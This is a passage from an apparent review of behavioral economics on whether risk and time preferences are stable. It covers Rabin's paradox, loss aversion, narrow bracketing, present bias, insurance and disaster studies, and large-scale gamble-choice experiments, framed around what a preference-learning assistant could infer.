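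*Asset Integration and Attitudes to Risk* (Andersen, Cox and colleagues, 2017) found a different result using the same design with 220 adults in Greater Copenhagen and larger sums, such as 300 and 2,700 kroner (about $45 and $406). Participants' caution did not decline significantly as the sure amount grew, so the assumption held over the range the researchers could afford to test.

The team also had official wealth records for these people and 222 others, so they could test more directly how much of their wealth people appeared to add to the prizes when choosing between gambles. The participants owned 3.07 million kroner on average (about $463,000), but their choices were best explained by a model in which this wealth counted as 19 kroner ($2.86). When the researchers estimated the amount separately for each person, 77% chose as if they had less than 10 kroner, and nobody counted their wealth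 in full. The records omit cash and future earnings, but including them would widen the gap between what people owned and what they took into account.

### Utility of wealth or utility of income?

Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, accept Rabin's mathematics but argue that it refutes only one model. The axioms of expected utility theory don't specify whether the prizes are levels of total wealth, as Rabin assumes, or amounts of income, meaning changes in wealth. If they are income, a refusal at $50,000 of wealth and another at $60,000 concern the same stretch of the utility curve, from a loss of $100 to a gain of $110, so their implications don't compound.

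Cox and Sadiraj give an example of a curve that bends between a loss of $100 and a gain of $100 and is straight everywhere else:

v(y) = √(200 + y) − √200, for y between −100 and 100

Outside this range, the curve continues at the slope it had at each end. A person with this utility of income refuses the $100/$110 bet at every level of wealth but will risk $1,000 for any gain above about $1,692. One drawback, which Cox and Sadiraj acknowledge, is that the model implies people put the same amount into risky assets however rich they are. They therefore also propose a more general model in which utility depends on income and initial wealth as two separate quantities.

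Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, replies that utility of income is reference dependence under another name and doesn't belong to expected utility theory. Under that theory, as economists normally apply it, only final wealth matters. Suppose one person has $135 and can toss a coin to lose $8 or gain $10, while an otherwise identical person can take $135 or toss a coin for $127 or $145. Both face the same final amounts, so they should make the same choice. With utility of income they may choose differently, because the first person could lose money and the second can only gain.

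Wakker's distinction also limits what the Atlanta experiment can show. Harrison and colleagues offered students the second kind of choice, in which every outcome was a gain. Rabin's assumption is most plausible for the first kind, in which a richer person faces the same possible loss of $8. The two kinds of choice are interchangeable only if people care solely about their final wealth, which is the claim in dispute.

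The disagreement over names matters for judging rationality, since Wakker considers reference dependence irrational and doesn't want the term "expected utility" to cover it. It matters less for learning, because in both accounts a learner has to know the point from which the person counts gains and losses. Wakker shows that, given this point, a simple form of loss aversion explains the refusal without any other curvature. If a lost dollar counts for more than 1.1 times as much as a gained dollar, the $100/$110 bet isn't worth taking, and most estimates of this loss weight are close to 2.

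### Pessimism about the odds

A person could also refuse the bet because they give a 50% chance of winning less than 50% weight in their decision. Someone with no utility curvature refuses whenever the weight on winning is below 100/210, or 0.476. Wakker cites an average weight of 0.42 from studies of prospect theory. At that weight, the bet is worth 0.42 × $110 − 0.58 × $100 = −$11.80. This explanation doesn't imply absurd refusals of large bets, because a large enough gain always makes up for the low weight.

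Beliefs can have the same effect as weights. A person who thinks they have a 47% chance of winning will refuse the bet even if they care only about the average payout. Whitmeyer (2024) shows in *Calibrating the Subjective* that if an observer doesn't know the person's probabilities, a refusal implies only that the person must also refuse any bet on the same event with at least as large a loss and no better a ratio of gain to loss. Someone who refuses to risk $100 for $110 must refuse to risk $1,000 for $1,100, but might risk $1,000 for $1,200. Whitmeyer extends this to laboratory gambles by arguing that people need not adopt the odds an experimenter states. That is implausible for a coin toss in plain view, but much more reasonable for investments or job offers, where nobody knows the odds and a learner can easily mistake pessimism about them for a dislike of risk.

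Safra and Segal showed that a similar problem arises in many theories that drop some of the axioms of expected utility theory but still assume that people care about final wealth. Their proofs require the theory to be smooth, so that a person comes close to ignoring risk as bets become very small. They also require certain regularities in how caution changes from one gamble to another.

Theories with a kink can explain why someone refuses a small bet without implying that they would refuse very favorable large ones. In one example from Safra and Segal, a gamble's value is the amount w for which the average of min(x, (w + x)/2) over the gamble's outcomes x equals w. This formula gives outcomes above w half as much weight per dollar as outcomes below it. A person who values gambles this way refuses to risk $100 on a 50-50 bet for any gain under $200, but accepts every 50-50 bet in which the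 gain is more than twice the loss. The kink is always at the gamble's own value, so it produces caution over small sums while the rest of the curve stays straight.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers in Rotterdam tested curvature, probability weighting and loss aversion against each other as explanations for refusing small bets. Of their 77 students, 88% refused a 50-50 bet to lose €10 or gain €11. The researchers then measured each student's balancing probability, the chance of winning at which a gain and a loss would carry equal weight in the decision. Under a theory that weights the probabilities of gains and losses by the same rule, the balancing probability averaged 63%, and 74% of students still refused the bet at their own balancing probability. Under prospect theory, which allows different rules for gains and losses, it averaged 52%, and 87% refused.

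The students' utility was nearly linear over these amounts, and they gave losses about twice the weight of gains. These measurements leave loss aversion as the best explanation, but they support it only by ruling out the alternatives.

A final pair of choices tested reference dependence directly. In one version, the students had already received a payment and could risk €10 of it to win €11. In the other, they chose between €10 for sure and a gamble for €21 or nothing, with an extra €1 either way. The final amounts were identical, but 78% chose the safe option in the first version and 62% in the second. Students who cared only about final amounts would not have changed their answers.

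The framing test only partly supports the researchers' conclusion that loss aversion is the sole cause of the paradox, because most students still played safe when none of the outcomes looked like a loss. Some of them may have treated the sure €10 as already theirs, so that ending up with nothing felt like losing it. If so, the test understates the effect of reference dependence, but it can't show by how much. The problem also extends to health. *Rabin's Paradox for Health Outcomes* (2019) reports a test within individuals and finds that the paradox may have wide implications for health economics, which often assumes expected utility.

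### Judging each bet alone

Loss aversion explains the refusal only if people judge the bet separately from everything else that could happen to their money. Economists call this narrow bracketing, or narrow framing. A person who brackets broadly considers how the bet would combine with their savings, investments and other bets they expect to face.

Judging bets one at a time rather than together can make a large difference to what a person accepts. Suppose someone counts losses double and otherwise has linear utility. A coin toss that loses $100 or wins $110 is worth ½ × $110 − ½ × $200 = −$45 to them, so they refuse it. A package of 100 such tosses yields $500 on average, with a 31% chance of a net loss. Even with a net loss counted double, the package is worth about $285 to them, so they should accept it. But if they consider the tosses one at a time, they will refuse all 100.

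*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this idea. An investor whose wealth at the end of the year is uncertain has some chance of reaching any given target. Accepting the toss lets them reach the target if they would otherwise have finished up to $110 short and they win. It makes them miss the target if they would otherwise have finished less than $100 above it and they lose. When wealth is uncertain enough, all the amounts close to the target are about equally likely, so the investor is more likely to finish in the $110 range below it than in the $100 range above it. Accepting therefore improves the chance of reaching any target, so any such investor who prefers more money to less should accept, however cautious or loss averse they are.

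This requires only modest uncertainty. For the $100/$110 bet, a standard deviation of $1,557 or $1,997 is enough, depending on which of two common bell-like distributions describes the investor's wealth. An investor with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the American stock market faces a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year. Yet many people with far more at stake refuse such bets. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of clients of an American bank, whose median wealth was over $10 million, in which 71% refused a hypothetical coin toss to lose $500 or gain $550.

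The result applies to expected utility theory, prospect theory and every other theory in which people prefer better chances of more money. It doesn't depend on how people would treat enormous bets. People who face ordinary financial risks and refuse these bets either choose options that give them a worse chance of reaching any target amount of money, or ignore their other risks. The second explanation, narrow bracketing, is far more plausible. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) suggests that people bracket narrowly because the gamble in front of them comes to mind more easily than the rest of their wealth.

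Narrow bracketing and reference dependence are easy to confuse because both make people ignore total wealth. Reference dependence concerns where a person draws the line between gains and losses, while bracketing concerns which risks they combine before comparing the total with that line. The Rotterdam experiment moved that line. To test bracketing, a researcher would have to offer the same bets separately and together, or remind people of their other risks before they choose.

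### What a learner can infer

The theorem rules out one way of extrapolating, in which a learner attributes caution over small bets to the curvature of utility over total wealth and then uses the same curve for large decisions. It doesn't show that people lack risk preferences or make them up on the spot. Someone who counts losses double and judges every bet alone will refuse the $100/$110 bet today, next year and after winning the lottery, so their risk preferences are very stable.

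The other explanations avoid absurd predictions, but they make different predictions about what the person would do with more at stake. Suppose a client with $100,000 has refused the $100/$110 bet, and the assistant wants to know what gain would persuade the client to risk $10,000 on a coin toss. Each model in this table accounts for the refusal.

| Explanation of the refusal | Gain needed to risk $10,000 |
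|---|---|
| Exponential utility of wealth, a = 0.00091 | no gain is enough |
| Losses count double | $20,000 |
| Cox and Sadiraj's utility of income | $17,281 |
| A weight of 0.47 on winning | $11,277 |

Models within the same family can also predict different choices. If losses always count double, the client will refuse every scaled-up version of the original bet, such as losing $10,000 or gaining $11,000. In *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), the penalty for losses weakens as the stakes rise, so a person can refuse the small bet and accept larger versions of it. This result illustrates how the model works and doesn't show whether people behave this way.

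To choose between these models, the assistant would need to see how the client responds to higher stakes, to the same final amounts described as gains and as losses, and to several bets offered as a package. Even then, the client's caution over small stakes might come partly from perceiving the amounts imprecisely, and the assistant's developers would still have to decide whether to respect that caution. But if the client refuses single bets and accepts the package, the refusals are a poor guide to how much risk the client would accept in a pension, which is also a package of many risks.

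## Do people discount the future at a stable rate?

Suppose someone gives a payment that is t days away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.2t). They value $110 tomorrow at 110/1.2, or about $92, so they would rather have $100 today. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 is worth 100/7 = $14.29 and the $110 is worth 110/7.2 = $15.28, so they prefer to wait the extra day. Their preference switches once the earlier payment is more than five days away, whereas someone who discounts exponentially would make the same choice however far off the two payments were.

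In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), 34 of 36 participants switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as both delays shrank. Predicting from such a reversal that a person will plan to wait for the $110 and then take the $100 on day 30 requires an assumption that the reversal itself doesn't support. The assumption matters because an algorithm can allow for hyperbolic discounting when it infers what someone wants, and an assistant that did so might lock a client's savings away to protect the client's plans.

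### Reversals and changes of mind

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties. Preferences are stationary if, for choices made on the same day, delaying both payments equally never changes which one the person prefers. They are time invariant if the person weighs delays the same way on any date, so that someone who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow would, a month from now, still prefer $100 that day to $110 the next. They are time consistent if the person's ranking of two payments on fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach.

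The person in the example is not stationary. If they are time invariant, they will be just as impatient on day 30 as they are today, so they will take the $100 and abandon their plan to wait. But someone else might give the same answers today because their rent is due tonight, and once the rent is paid, they will wait on day 30 as planned. Conversely, someone who is patient about both pairs of payments today may be short of cash on day 30 and abandon their plan to wait. Halevy proves that any two of the properties imply the third, so a reversal in a single session implies a later change of mind only if the person is time invariant.

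The distinction also affects what an assistant should try to correct. *Time consistency and stationarity*, a philosophical discussion of Halevy's result, finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. A client who needs money urgently this week but can wait next month violates stationarity without making a mistake.

Halevy measured all three properties by asking first-year students in Vancouver to choose between $100 today and various amounts, from $99 to $110, a week later. They also chose between $100 in four weeks and the same amounts in five weeks. Four weeks later, when that $100 was available immediately, they chose again. The amount at which a student switches to the later payment measures their impatience, and each property requires two of these amounts to match. The table gives the results for 117 students.

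| Property | Choices compared | Same amount | Within $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | Payments now and payments in four weeks, both judged in week 0 | 66 (56%) | 80 (68%) |
| Time invariance | Immediate payments, judged in week 0 and in week 4 | 53 (45%) | 67 (57%) |
| Time consistency | Payments in weeks 4 and 5, judged in week 0 and in week 4 | 56 (48%) | 70 (60%) |
| All three | | 41 (35%) | 56 (48%) |

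On the stricter count, 51 students were not stationary, and 36 of them (71%) later changed their minds. Of the 66 who were stationary, 25 (38%) did. Non-stationary choices in the first session are therefore a useful warning sign, but a learner that relied on them would miss many of the people who later change their plans.

Only three of the 117 students fitted the pattern in the opening example, showing present bias in the first session and the same impatience about immediate payments four weeks later. Most of those who changed their minds weighed immediate payments differently in the two sessions, which no fixed discount function allows. Some mismatches must come from careless answers, and Halevy didn't repeat any question immediately to find out how many. But random errors would not all go in one direction, and the average amount students wanted for waiting a week rose from $103.68 in the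 first session to $104.92 in the second. Shortage of cash may be part of the reason. Of the 25 students who took every immediate payment on offer in at least one session, only four were time invariant.

### Changing plans for good reasons

Asking people again when the date arrives avoids assuming time invariance, but by then they may have learned something relevant. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance. When the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again on the day, only about 20% chose the healthy one. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that time-consistent people could produce the same figures, though many economists treat them as a standard case of present bias.

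In their example, each person has a 20% chance of feeling overfed on the day, which makes the healthy snack better by 5 units of utility. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1 unit. People who don't yet know how they will feel order the healthy snack, because its expected advantage (0.2 × 5 = 1) is larger than that of the unhealthy snack (0.8 × 1 = 0.8). If 38% of people don't know when they order and the rest do, about 50% order the healthy snack (38% + 0.2 × 62%). On the day, only the 20% who feel overfed still want it. Everyone who switches chooses the unhealthy snack, even though nobody has a problem with self-control.

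Strack and Taubinsky consider options that lie along a line, such as how much of a job to do this week rather than next. They assume that people have a favourite point and like options less the further they are from it. They prove that a researcher who knows a person's full ranking in advance can then demonstrate inconsistency only by finding two options that the person ranks one way beforehand and the opposite way every time the date arrives. They know of no study of revised plans that contains such a pair.

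They also calculate how far off an estimate of present bias can be. Suppose a person plans to split a job equally between two dates but, on the first date, does 45% of it on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The usual assumptions give β = 0.82 if the cost of effort rises with the square of the work done, and 0.67 if it rises with the cube. Other assumptions about what the person learns between planning and working fit the data equally well but give values of β from 0.15 to 8.17. A β of 0.15 implies extreme present bias, while 8.17 implies that the person gives later effort about eight times the weight of immediate effort. Observing more revisions would not narrow this range, because the calculation already assumes that the researcher knows how often each revision occurs.

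The prices people put on their options can show whether they are time-inconsistent, even when their choices alone can't. Suppose that a week ahead, someone would give up $1 of a payment due much later to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, they would give up $5 of that payment for the healthy snack 20% of the time and $1 of it for the unhealthy one 80% of the time. On average, the healthy snack is worth 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20 more to them. With accurate expectations, a time-consistent person's average would equal the advance price of $1, so this person is inconsistent. The method works only if hunger doesn't change how much the person values the later money. A learner that records only which plans people revise can't make this comparison.

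### The same people a year later

A stable discount function can produce broken plans, as the gym-goer's did, so researchers can't tell from broken plans alone whether discounting is stable. They have to measure the same people repeatedly. Meier and Sprenger did this for *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* at a centre in Boston that helps people on low incomes with their tax returns. In 2007 and 2008, visitors made 22 choices between $50 and a smaller, earlier sum. Some choices were between a payment now and a payment in either one or six months, and others were between payments in six and seven months. A tenth of the participants received the payment they had chosen in one of the 22.

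The group as a whole hardly changed between the two years. In both, the best-fitting beta-delta model had a β of about 0.71 and a δ of about 0.95 per month, which is equivalent to discounting at about 75% a year. But a group average can stay the same while individuals change. Only 203 people gave usable answers in both years. They made the same decision both times for 73% of the choices, and the correlation between the years was 0.46.

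This correlation overstates how stable the differences between people are, because it partly reflects differences between the choices. In either year, more people will wait a month for $50 if the alternative is $22 than if it is $49. When Meier and Sprenger simulated people with identical preferences and a moderate amount of noise, the correlation was 0.45. The estimates of each person's β and δ are more informative. Between the two years, they correlated at 0.36 for β and 0.25 for δ. If each estimate is a lasting value plus an unrelated error, these correlations mean that lasting differences between people account for about a third of the variation in β and a quarter of the variation in δ. The rest is noise or real change.

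Noise could reasonably explain the changes in measured preferences even if each person's β and δ are fixed, since the estimates came from only three switching points per person. If preferences instead depend on context, they should shift when people's lives change, which Meier and Sprenger could test with official tax records. Over the year, income rose by at least 30% for 27% of the 203 people and fell by at least 30% for 17%. Yet income, employment, family size, tax refunds and demographic details together explained only 3% to 8% of the changes in measured preferences. If context is responsible, it must be something that changes too quickly for a tax return to record. Wiegand's *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time* reports systematic variation in the same person's discounting over fairly short periods, which random error alone would not produce.

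People's tendency to change their plans is no more stable. Strack and Taubinsky cite a food experiment in which people's tendency to switch towards less healthy options correlated at only 0.20 to 0.33 between two occasions. On the assumptions used above for the Boston data, stable differences explain 20% to 33% of the variation, and most of it comes from changing tastes, new information and error. Strack and Taubinsky put the stable share at only 4% to 11% because they square the correlations. Squaring gives the share of one occasion's variation that the other occasion predicts, which understates the stable share when both measures are noisy.

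### Impatience or curvature?

The Boston estimates assume that utility is linear, which inflates the discount rate if utility is curved. Suppose a client is indifferent between $80 today and $100 in a year. With linear utility, the later payment has a weight of 80/100 = 0.8, which corresponds to a discount rate of 25% a year. With square-root utility, the weight is √80/√100 = 0.894, and the rate is 11.8%. The client wants a large bonus for waiting partly because the extra $20 adds little utility, so a learner that assumes linear utility will overestimate the client's impatience.

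The correction is very sensitive to the amount of curvature. Using the parameter ρ from earlier, and applying utility to the payment alone, the discount rate is

(100/80)^(1−ρ) − 1

The Innsbruck students' average ρ ranged from 0.39 to 0.84, depending on which gambling task they did. For this client, a ρ of 0.39 implies a discount rate of 14.6%, and a ρ of 0.84 implies a rate of 3.6%.

A client with linear utility who discounts at 25% a year and a client with square-root utility who discounts at 11.8% will make the same choice between any two single payments, because both value a payment in t years the same as 0.8^t times that amount today. Under this form of utility, curvature and discounting therefore can't be identified separately from these choices, even with unlimited data.

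The two clients behave differently when they can divide money between dates. Economists call this task a convex time budget. Suppose each client has 100 tokens, and each token is worth 80 cents today or $1 in a year. The client with linear utility doesn't care how to divide them, and will put every token on today if the value today rises to 81 cents. The client with square-root utility strictly prefers an even split, $40 today and $50 in a year, and will adjust it only slightly when the token values change. In general, the best split satisfies

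later payment / earlier payment = [D × (1 + r)]^(1/ρ)

Here D is the weight on the later payment, and r is the interest the task offers for waiting (25% in this example). A learner can work out ρ from how the split changes with r, and then work out D from the size of the split. Andreoni and Sprenger developed the task for this purpose in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* and found lower discount rates than standard methods produce.

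### How much depends on the method

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) combined 220 estimates of the present-bias parameter β from 28 articles that used the convex time budget task. People were present biased on average, but the estimates varied widely between studies, mainly depending on whether participants divided money or something else, such as tedious work. There were also signs that researchers selectively reported results that showed present bias, and correcting for this weakened the effect of what participants divided.

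*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, a broader study by Cheung, Tymula and Wang, estimates an average β of 0.94 for money (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97) and 0.75 for other rewards (0.64 to 0.86). Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, but weaker than for rewards such as real consumption. An immediate reward counts for about 6% more than it would without present bias when β is 0.94, and a third more when β is 0.75.

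One explanation is that money doesn't have to be spent on the day it arrives. As Andreoni and Sprenger point out, participants with reasonable access to credit should borrow wherever it is cheap and save wherever the return is high, including in the experiment. Their choices would then reflect the interest rates available to them much more than their patience. Choices about effort are less exposed to this problem because people can't deposit rest in a savings account as they can money.

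The gap may also depend on details of the experiments. Halevy notes that in a prominent comparison of money and effort, participants made their advance decisions about work in a laboratory and their later ones online, so the setting changed along with the date. Many experimenters also delay even the "immediate" payments slightly, so that every payment is equally easy to collect. *How Soon is Now?* raises the concern that this delay could hide present bias for money, and Imai and colleagues found that its length does affect the estimates.

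Discount rates vary even more than present bias. Meier and Sprenger cite a review in which estimates ranged from zero to thousands of percent a year. In *Individual Discount Rates*, Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2025) examined how much of this variation comes from differences in methods and participants. After correcting for selective publication, they found an average rate of 33% a year, which means that a payment a year away counts for about a quarter less than an immediate one. People were less patient about health than about money, and more patient when the question was framed negatively. An earlier version of the paper, based on 434 estimates from 27 studies, identified experimental design as the main influence on the results.

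By a rough calculation, the type of reward may affect β more than lasting differences between people do. The individual estimates of β in Boston had a standard deviation of 0.21. If lasting differences make up 36% of the variance, their standard deviation is √0.36 × 0.21, or about 0.13. Switching from money to other rewards lowers the average β by 0.19, about one and a half times that standard deviation. The ratio is only indicative, because the Boston participants are not typical of everyone. But a learner that knows exactly who its client is and ignores what the client is choosing between may be missing the more useful information.

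### Does curvature carry over from risk to delay?

Many researchers can't offer convex budgets, so they estimate ρ from gambles and use it to correct the discount rate. This works only if the same utility curve applies to gambles and choices over time. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) tested that assumption in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*. They had 80 students in San Diego each divide 100 tokens between an earlier and a later payment 84 times. The earlier payment was always a week away, and the later one came four or eight weeks after it.

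In one condition, the students would receive both payments for certain. In another, each payment had an independent 50% chance of arriving. Under expected utility theory with a discount function, students should divide their tokens the same way in both conditions, because halving the weight on both payments leaves the best split unchanged. But 85% of the students divided their tokens differently, doing so in an average of 11 of 14 comparisons. Students put every token on a single date in 81% of allocations when the payments were certain, as they would if utility were nearly linear, but in only 26% when the payments were risky.

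If people have nearly linear utility for certain payments and curved utility for risky ones, the usual correction is too large. For the client who is indifferent between $80 today and $100 in a year, it would give a discount rate of 11.8% when the true rate is 25%.

The experiment also suggests a different source of present bias. In ordinary life, money in hand is certain and promised money isn't, so a preference for certainty can look like impatience. When the earlier payment was certain and the later one had an 80% chance of arriving, students put more money on the earlier date than when the chances were 50% and 40%, although the ratio was the same. When only the later payment was certain, they favoured the later date. When both payments were risky, they behaved much as the standard theory predicts.

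In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, a comment on the experiment, Cheung (2015) attributes at least part of the result to hedging. With two separate 50% draws, a student who splits the tokens between the two dates has a 75% chance of receiving something, compared with 50% for a student who puts them all on one date. The effect of risk fell by half when Cheung used a single draw for both payments, and it disappeared when he used price lists, which leave no room for hedging.

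The price-list result is hard to reconcile with two separate utility curves. At a weight of 0.8 on the later payment, someone with linear utility would accept $80 now in place of $100 later, and someone with square-root utility would accept $64. If risk changed the curve, adding it should have moved people's switching point. However, hedging doesn't explain the half of the effect that remained under the single draw, so the evidence doesn't support using the ρ estimated from gambles either. A learner can avoid the issue by estimating curvature from how its client divides guaranteed payments over time.

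Pension decisions involve both risk and delay. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, point out that standard models cannot in general combine separate risk and time preferences with both time consistency and indifference to when a risk is resolved. A model with separate parameters for risk and delay therefore implies either that savers may abandon their plans or that they care when they learn how their investments did, even if the news would not affect their decisions.

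## Can choices that shift with context come from stable preferences?

Someone who carries an umbrella only on wet days has one stable preference, to stay dry. An observer who recorded the umbrella but not the weather would think this person kept changing their mind. According to the context-dependent view, people's risk and time preferences are also stable, and measurements of them shift because of something researchers have left out of their description of the situation.

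### Adding the situation to the formula

Standard theories value an outcome x with a function u(x). The context-dependent view replaces it with u(x, c), where c describes the situation in which the person chooses. Suppose c is a reference point r, and the person counts losses double:

u(x, r) = x − r if x is at least r, and 2(x − r) if x is below r

Someone who ends up with $100 gets a utility of 10 if their reference point was $90 and −20 if it was $110. The same formula gives both utilities. Preferences are stable in this sense if one function describes the person's choices in every context and on every date. To learn that function, an algorithm has to observe the context c as well as the choices, and it needs choices from enough contexts to work out how c affects them.

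Researchers have proposed other candidates for c. One is the domain of life, since a person might be bold with money and cautious about health. Another is the set of options on offer. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, train neural networks that take a whole set of options and pick the preferred ones, so an option's appeal can depend on what else is available. A $40 bottle of wine may look more attractive on a list that runs up to $90 than on one where it is the most expensive. Recent experience, such as a stock market crash, could also matter, as could a physical or emotional state such as hunger or fear.

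A learner can observe the options on a screen and, usually, whether a decision is about money or health. Reference points and moods are harder to identify, because the learner often has to infer them from the same choices it is meant to explain.

### The same households, different policies

Insurance records are a good way to test whether risk preferences are stable, because the same household often buys several policies with its own money. A deductible is the part of each claim that the customer pays, and customers can usually lower it by paying a higher premium. If a household has a 4% chance of making a claim this year, cutting its deductible from $1,000 to $500 saves it $20 on average. With the exponential utility function from the discussion of small bets, a household whose a is 0.001 would pay up to about $41 for the cut, and one whose a is 0.002 up to about $81. If a household has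 the same chance of a claim on its car and home policies, but refuses the cut at $41 on the car policy and accepts it at $81 on the home policy, no single value of a explains both choices.

Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, made this kind of comparison for households that had chosen deductibles on both car and home insurance. They rejected the hypothesis that each household had one level of risk aversion. Many households were more risk averse about their homes than about their cars, and the result held under several alternative assumptions.

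The test still depends on a model of what the households believed. Barseghyan and colleagues assume that households maximise expected utility using the objective chances of a claim. If the household in the example thinks it has a 10% chance of claiming on its home, an a of 0.0008 explains both its choices. An a of 0.001 also implies the absurd refusals of large bets described earlier, which is a problem for the model even without comparing two policies.

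Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, therefore tested only whether employees who take more risk than their colleagues in one domain also take more in another. Their data covered 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, who in 2004 chose health, prescription drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance, and also decided how to invest their 401(k) retirement savings. The options within each domain differed almost entirely in how much financial risk they left with the employee. Alcoa had just introduced new benefits, so most employees could not keep their old choice of health, drug or dental cover.

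Employees' choices were more strongly correlated when the domains were similar. The correlation was 0.77 between the two kinds of disability insurance and 0.55 between health and drug insurance, but only 0.29 between health and short-term disability insurance. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as detailed demographic data did. The share of retirement savings in low-risk funds was barely correlated with the insurance choices (0.07 or less).

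Out-of-date investment choices don't seem to explain the low correlation. Among about 1,000 recent hires, who had made all six decisions within the past two years, the correlation between health insurance and retirement investment choices was 0.01. It was somewhat higher, though still very low, at 0.08 among employees who had adjusted their portfolio during the year. Einav and colleagues take this difference as a sign that financially sophisticated people fit the standard model better. Some employees may have had savings elsewhere, in which case the 401(k) would show only part of the risk they were taking.

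The insurance choices may also agree partly because employees chose all five policies on one worksheet during the same enrolment period. In each domain, more than half of them took the safest option. Someone who picks the most generous coverage every time will look consistently risk averse, even if they haven't thought about risk.

The size of the stakes could also belong in c. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' deductibles on three kinds of property insurance with their limits on two kinds of liability insurance, where far more money is at stake. Households kept their rank across decisions when the stakes were of the same magnitude, but not when they were very different. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. The pension assistant therefore should not use clients' choice of phone insurance to rank their tolerance for investment risk.

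### After an earthquake or a typhoon

To find out whether a disaster changes people's attitudes to risk, researchers need measurements from before it, which they rarely have. *Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2015) uses a Japanese survey that happened to ask people in January and February 2011 how much they would pay for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning 100,000 yen (about $1,000). The Great East Japan Earthquake struck that March, and the survey repeated the question in early 2012.

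Among 3,221 people, men who lived where the ground had shaken more strongly became more willing to take risks, while women showed no such pattern. A tenfold increase in ground acceleration reduced men's relative risk aversion by 5.3%, about half the average difference between men and women before the earthquake. The change was almost as large five years later, and men in harder-hit places also gambled more. Changes in income, assets and house prices did not account for the change in risk aversion.

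The effect on men disappeared when the analysis used only data from after the earthquake. Cautious people had tended to settle in places with a lower forecast risk of severe earthquakes, so comparing places afterward could not separate the earthquake's effect on people from their earlier choice of where to live. Many disaster studies have only data collected after the event.

A typhoon in Vietnam had the opposite effect. Kiely and Sugastti (2026), in *The Impact of Natural Disasters on Risk Preferences, Subjective Expectations*, followed 572 heads of rural households who had rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 before Typhoon Ketsana in 2009. Where excess rainfall was one standard deviation higher, people were 0.11 standard deviations more risk averse a year later and 0.14 after four years, or roughly 0.3 and 0.4 points on the scale. People in places with more excess rainfall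 also expected more storms at first, but this expectation faded while their risk aversion persisted. Pessimism about their future well-being explained a substantial part of the effect. In the formula, the typhoon may have changed c by making people more pessimistic, although pessimism could also affect how people rate themselves on a survey without affecting their choices.

Kiely and Sugastti report that studies of disasters have found changes in risk tolerance in both directions. People in rich countries have tended to become more tolerant of risk and people in poorer countries less tolerant. The exception is *Evolution of Risk Aversion over Five Years after a Major Natural Disaster*, which found lower risk aversion after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Studies of financial hardship consistently find that people become more cautious. How long the effects last also varies. Rockmore (2021),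 in *The Stability and Evolution of Risk Attitudes and Time Preferences*, found strong effects on both risk and time preferences one year after the 2006 earthquake in Yogyakarta, Indonesia. These effects differed between men and women and had vanished within eight years.

If recent experience is part of c, an event's effect should fade as the event recedes. A lasting effect is ambiguous, because one modeller can add "lived through the earthquake" to c and report that the man's u is unchanged, while another can report that his preferences changed in March 2011. Both describe the same choices, and their disagreement is testable only if the first modeller also specifies how experience matters, for example that its influence halves every two years or that a second earthquake has the same effect as the first.

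The shifts are also small compared with the differences between elicitation methods. A tenfold increase in shaking changed Japanese men's risk aversion by a twentieth, whereas the Innsbruck students' average ρ more than doubled from one task to another. This comparison is rough because the measures differ.

### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

The available options are the easiest part of the context to study because an experimenter controls them completely. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They trained neural networks to predict what share of people would choose each gamble. Each network could use only the information that a particular class of theories allows, so comparing their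 accuracy shows how much predictions improve when a theory can use more information.

The table gives the proportion of problems for which the model predicted the majority's choice.

| Model | What the value of a gamble can depend on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned curve | Its payoffs, weighted by the stated probabilities | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory with learned curves | Its payoffs, weighted by distorted probabilities | 82.33% |
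| Mixture of theories | Its payoffs and probabilities, on curves chosen by looking at both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Anything about either gamble | 84.81% |

Letting the value of a gamble depend on the competing gamble raised prediction accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points over prospect theory. Prospect theory itself improved on expected utility by less than one point. Accuracy barely improved when the utility of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but it improved markedly when utility could also depend on the competing gamble's payoffs. Adding the probabilities helped little more.

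The mixture model is one possible account of this dependence. It has two utility curves, only one of which shows loss aversion, and two probability curves, only one of which exaggerates small probabilities. The weight on each curve depends on both gambles, mainly on the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and how spread out the payoffs are. This is a fairly constrained version of u(x, c), and it performs within a percentage point of a network with no built-in theory.

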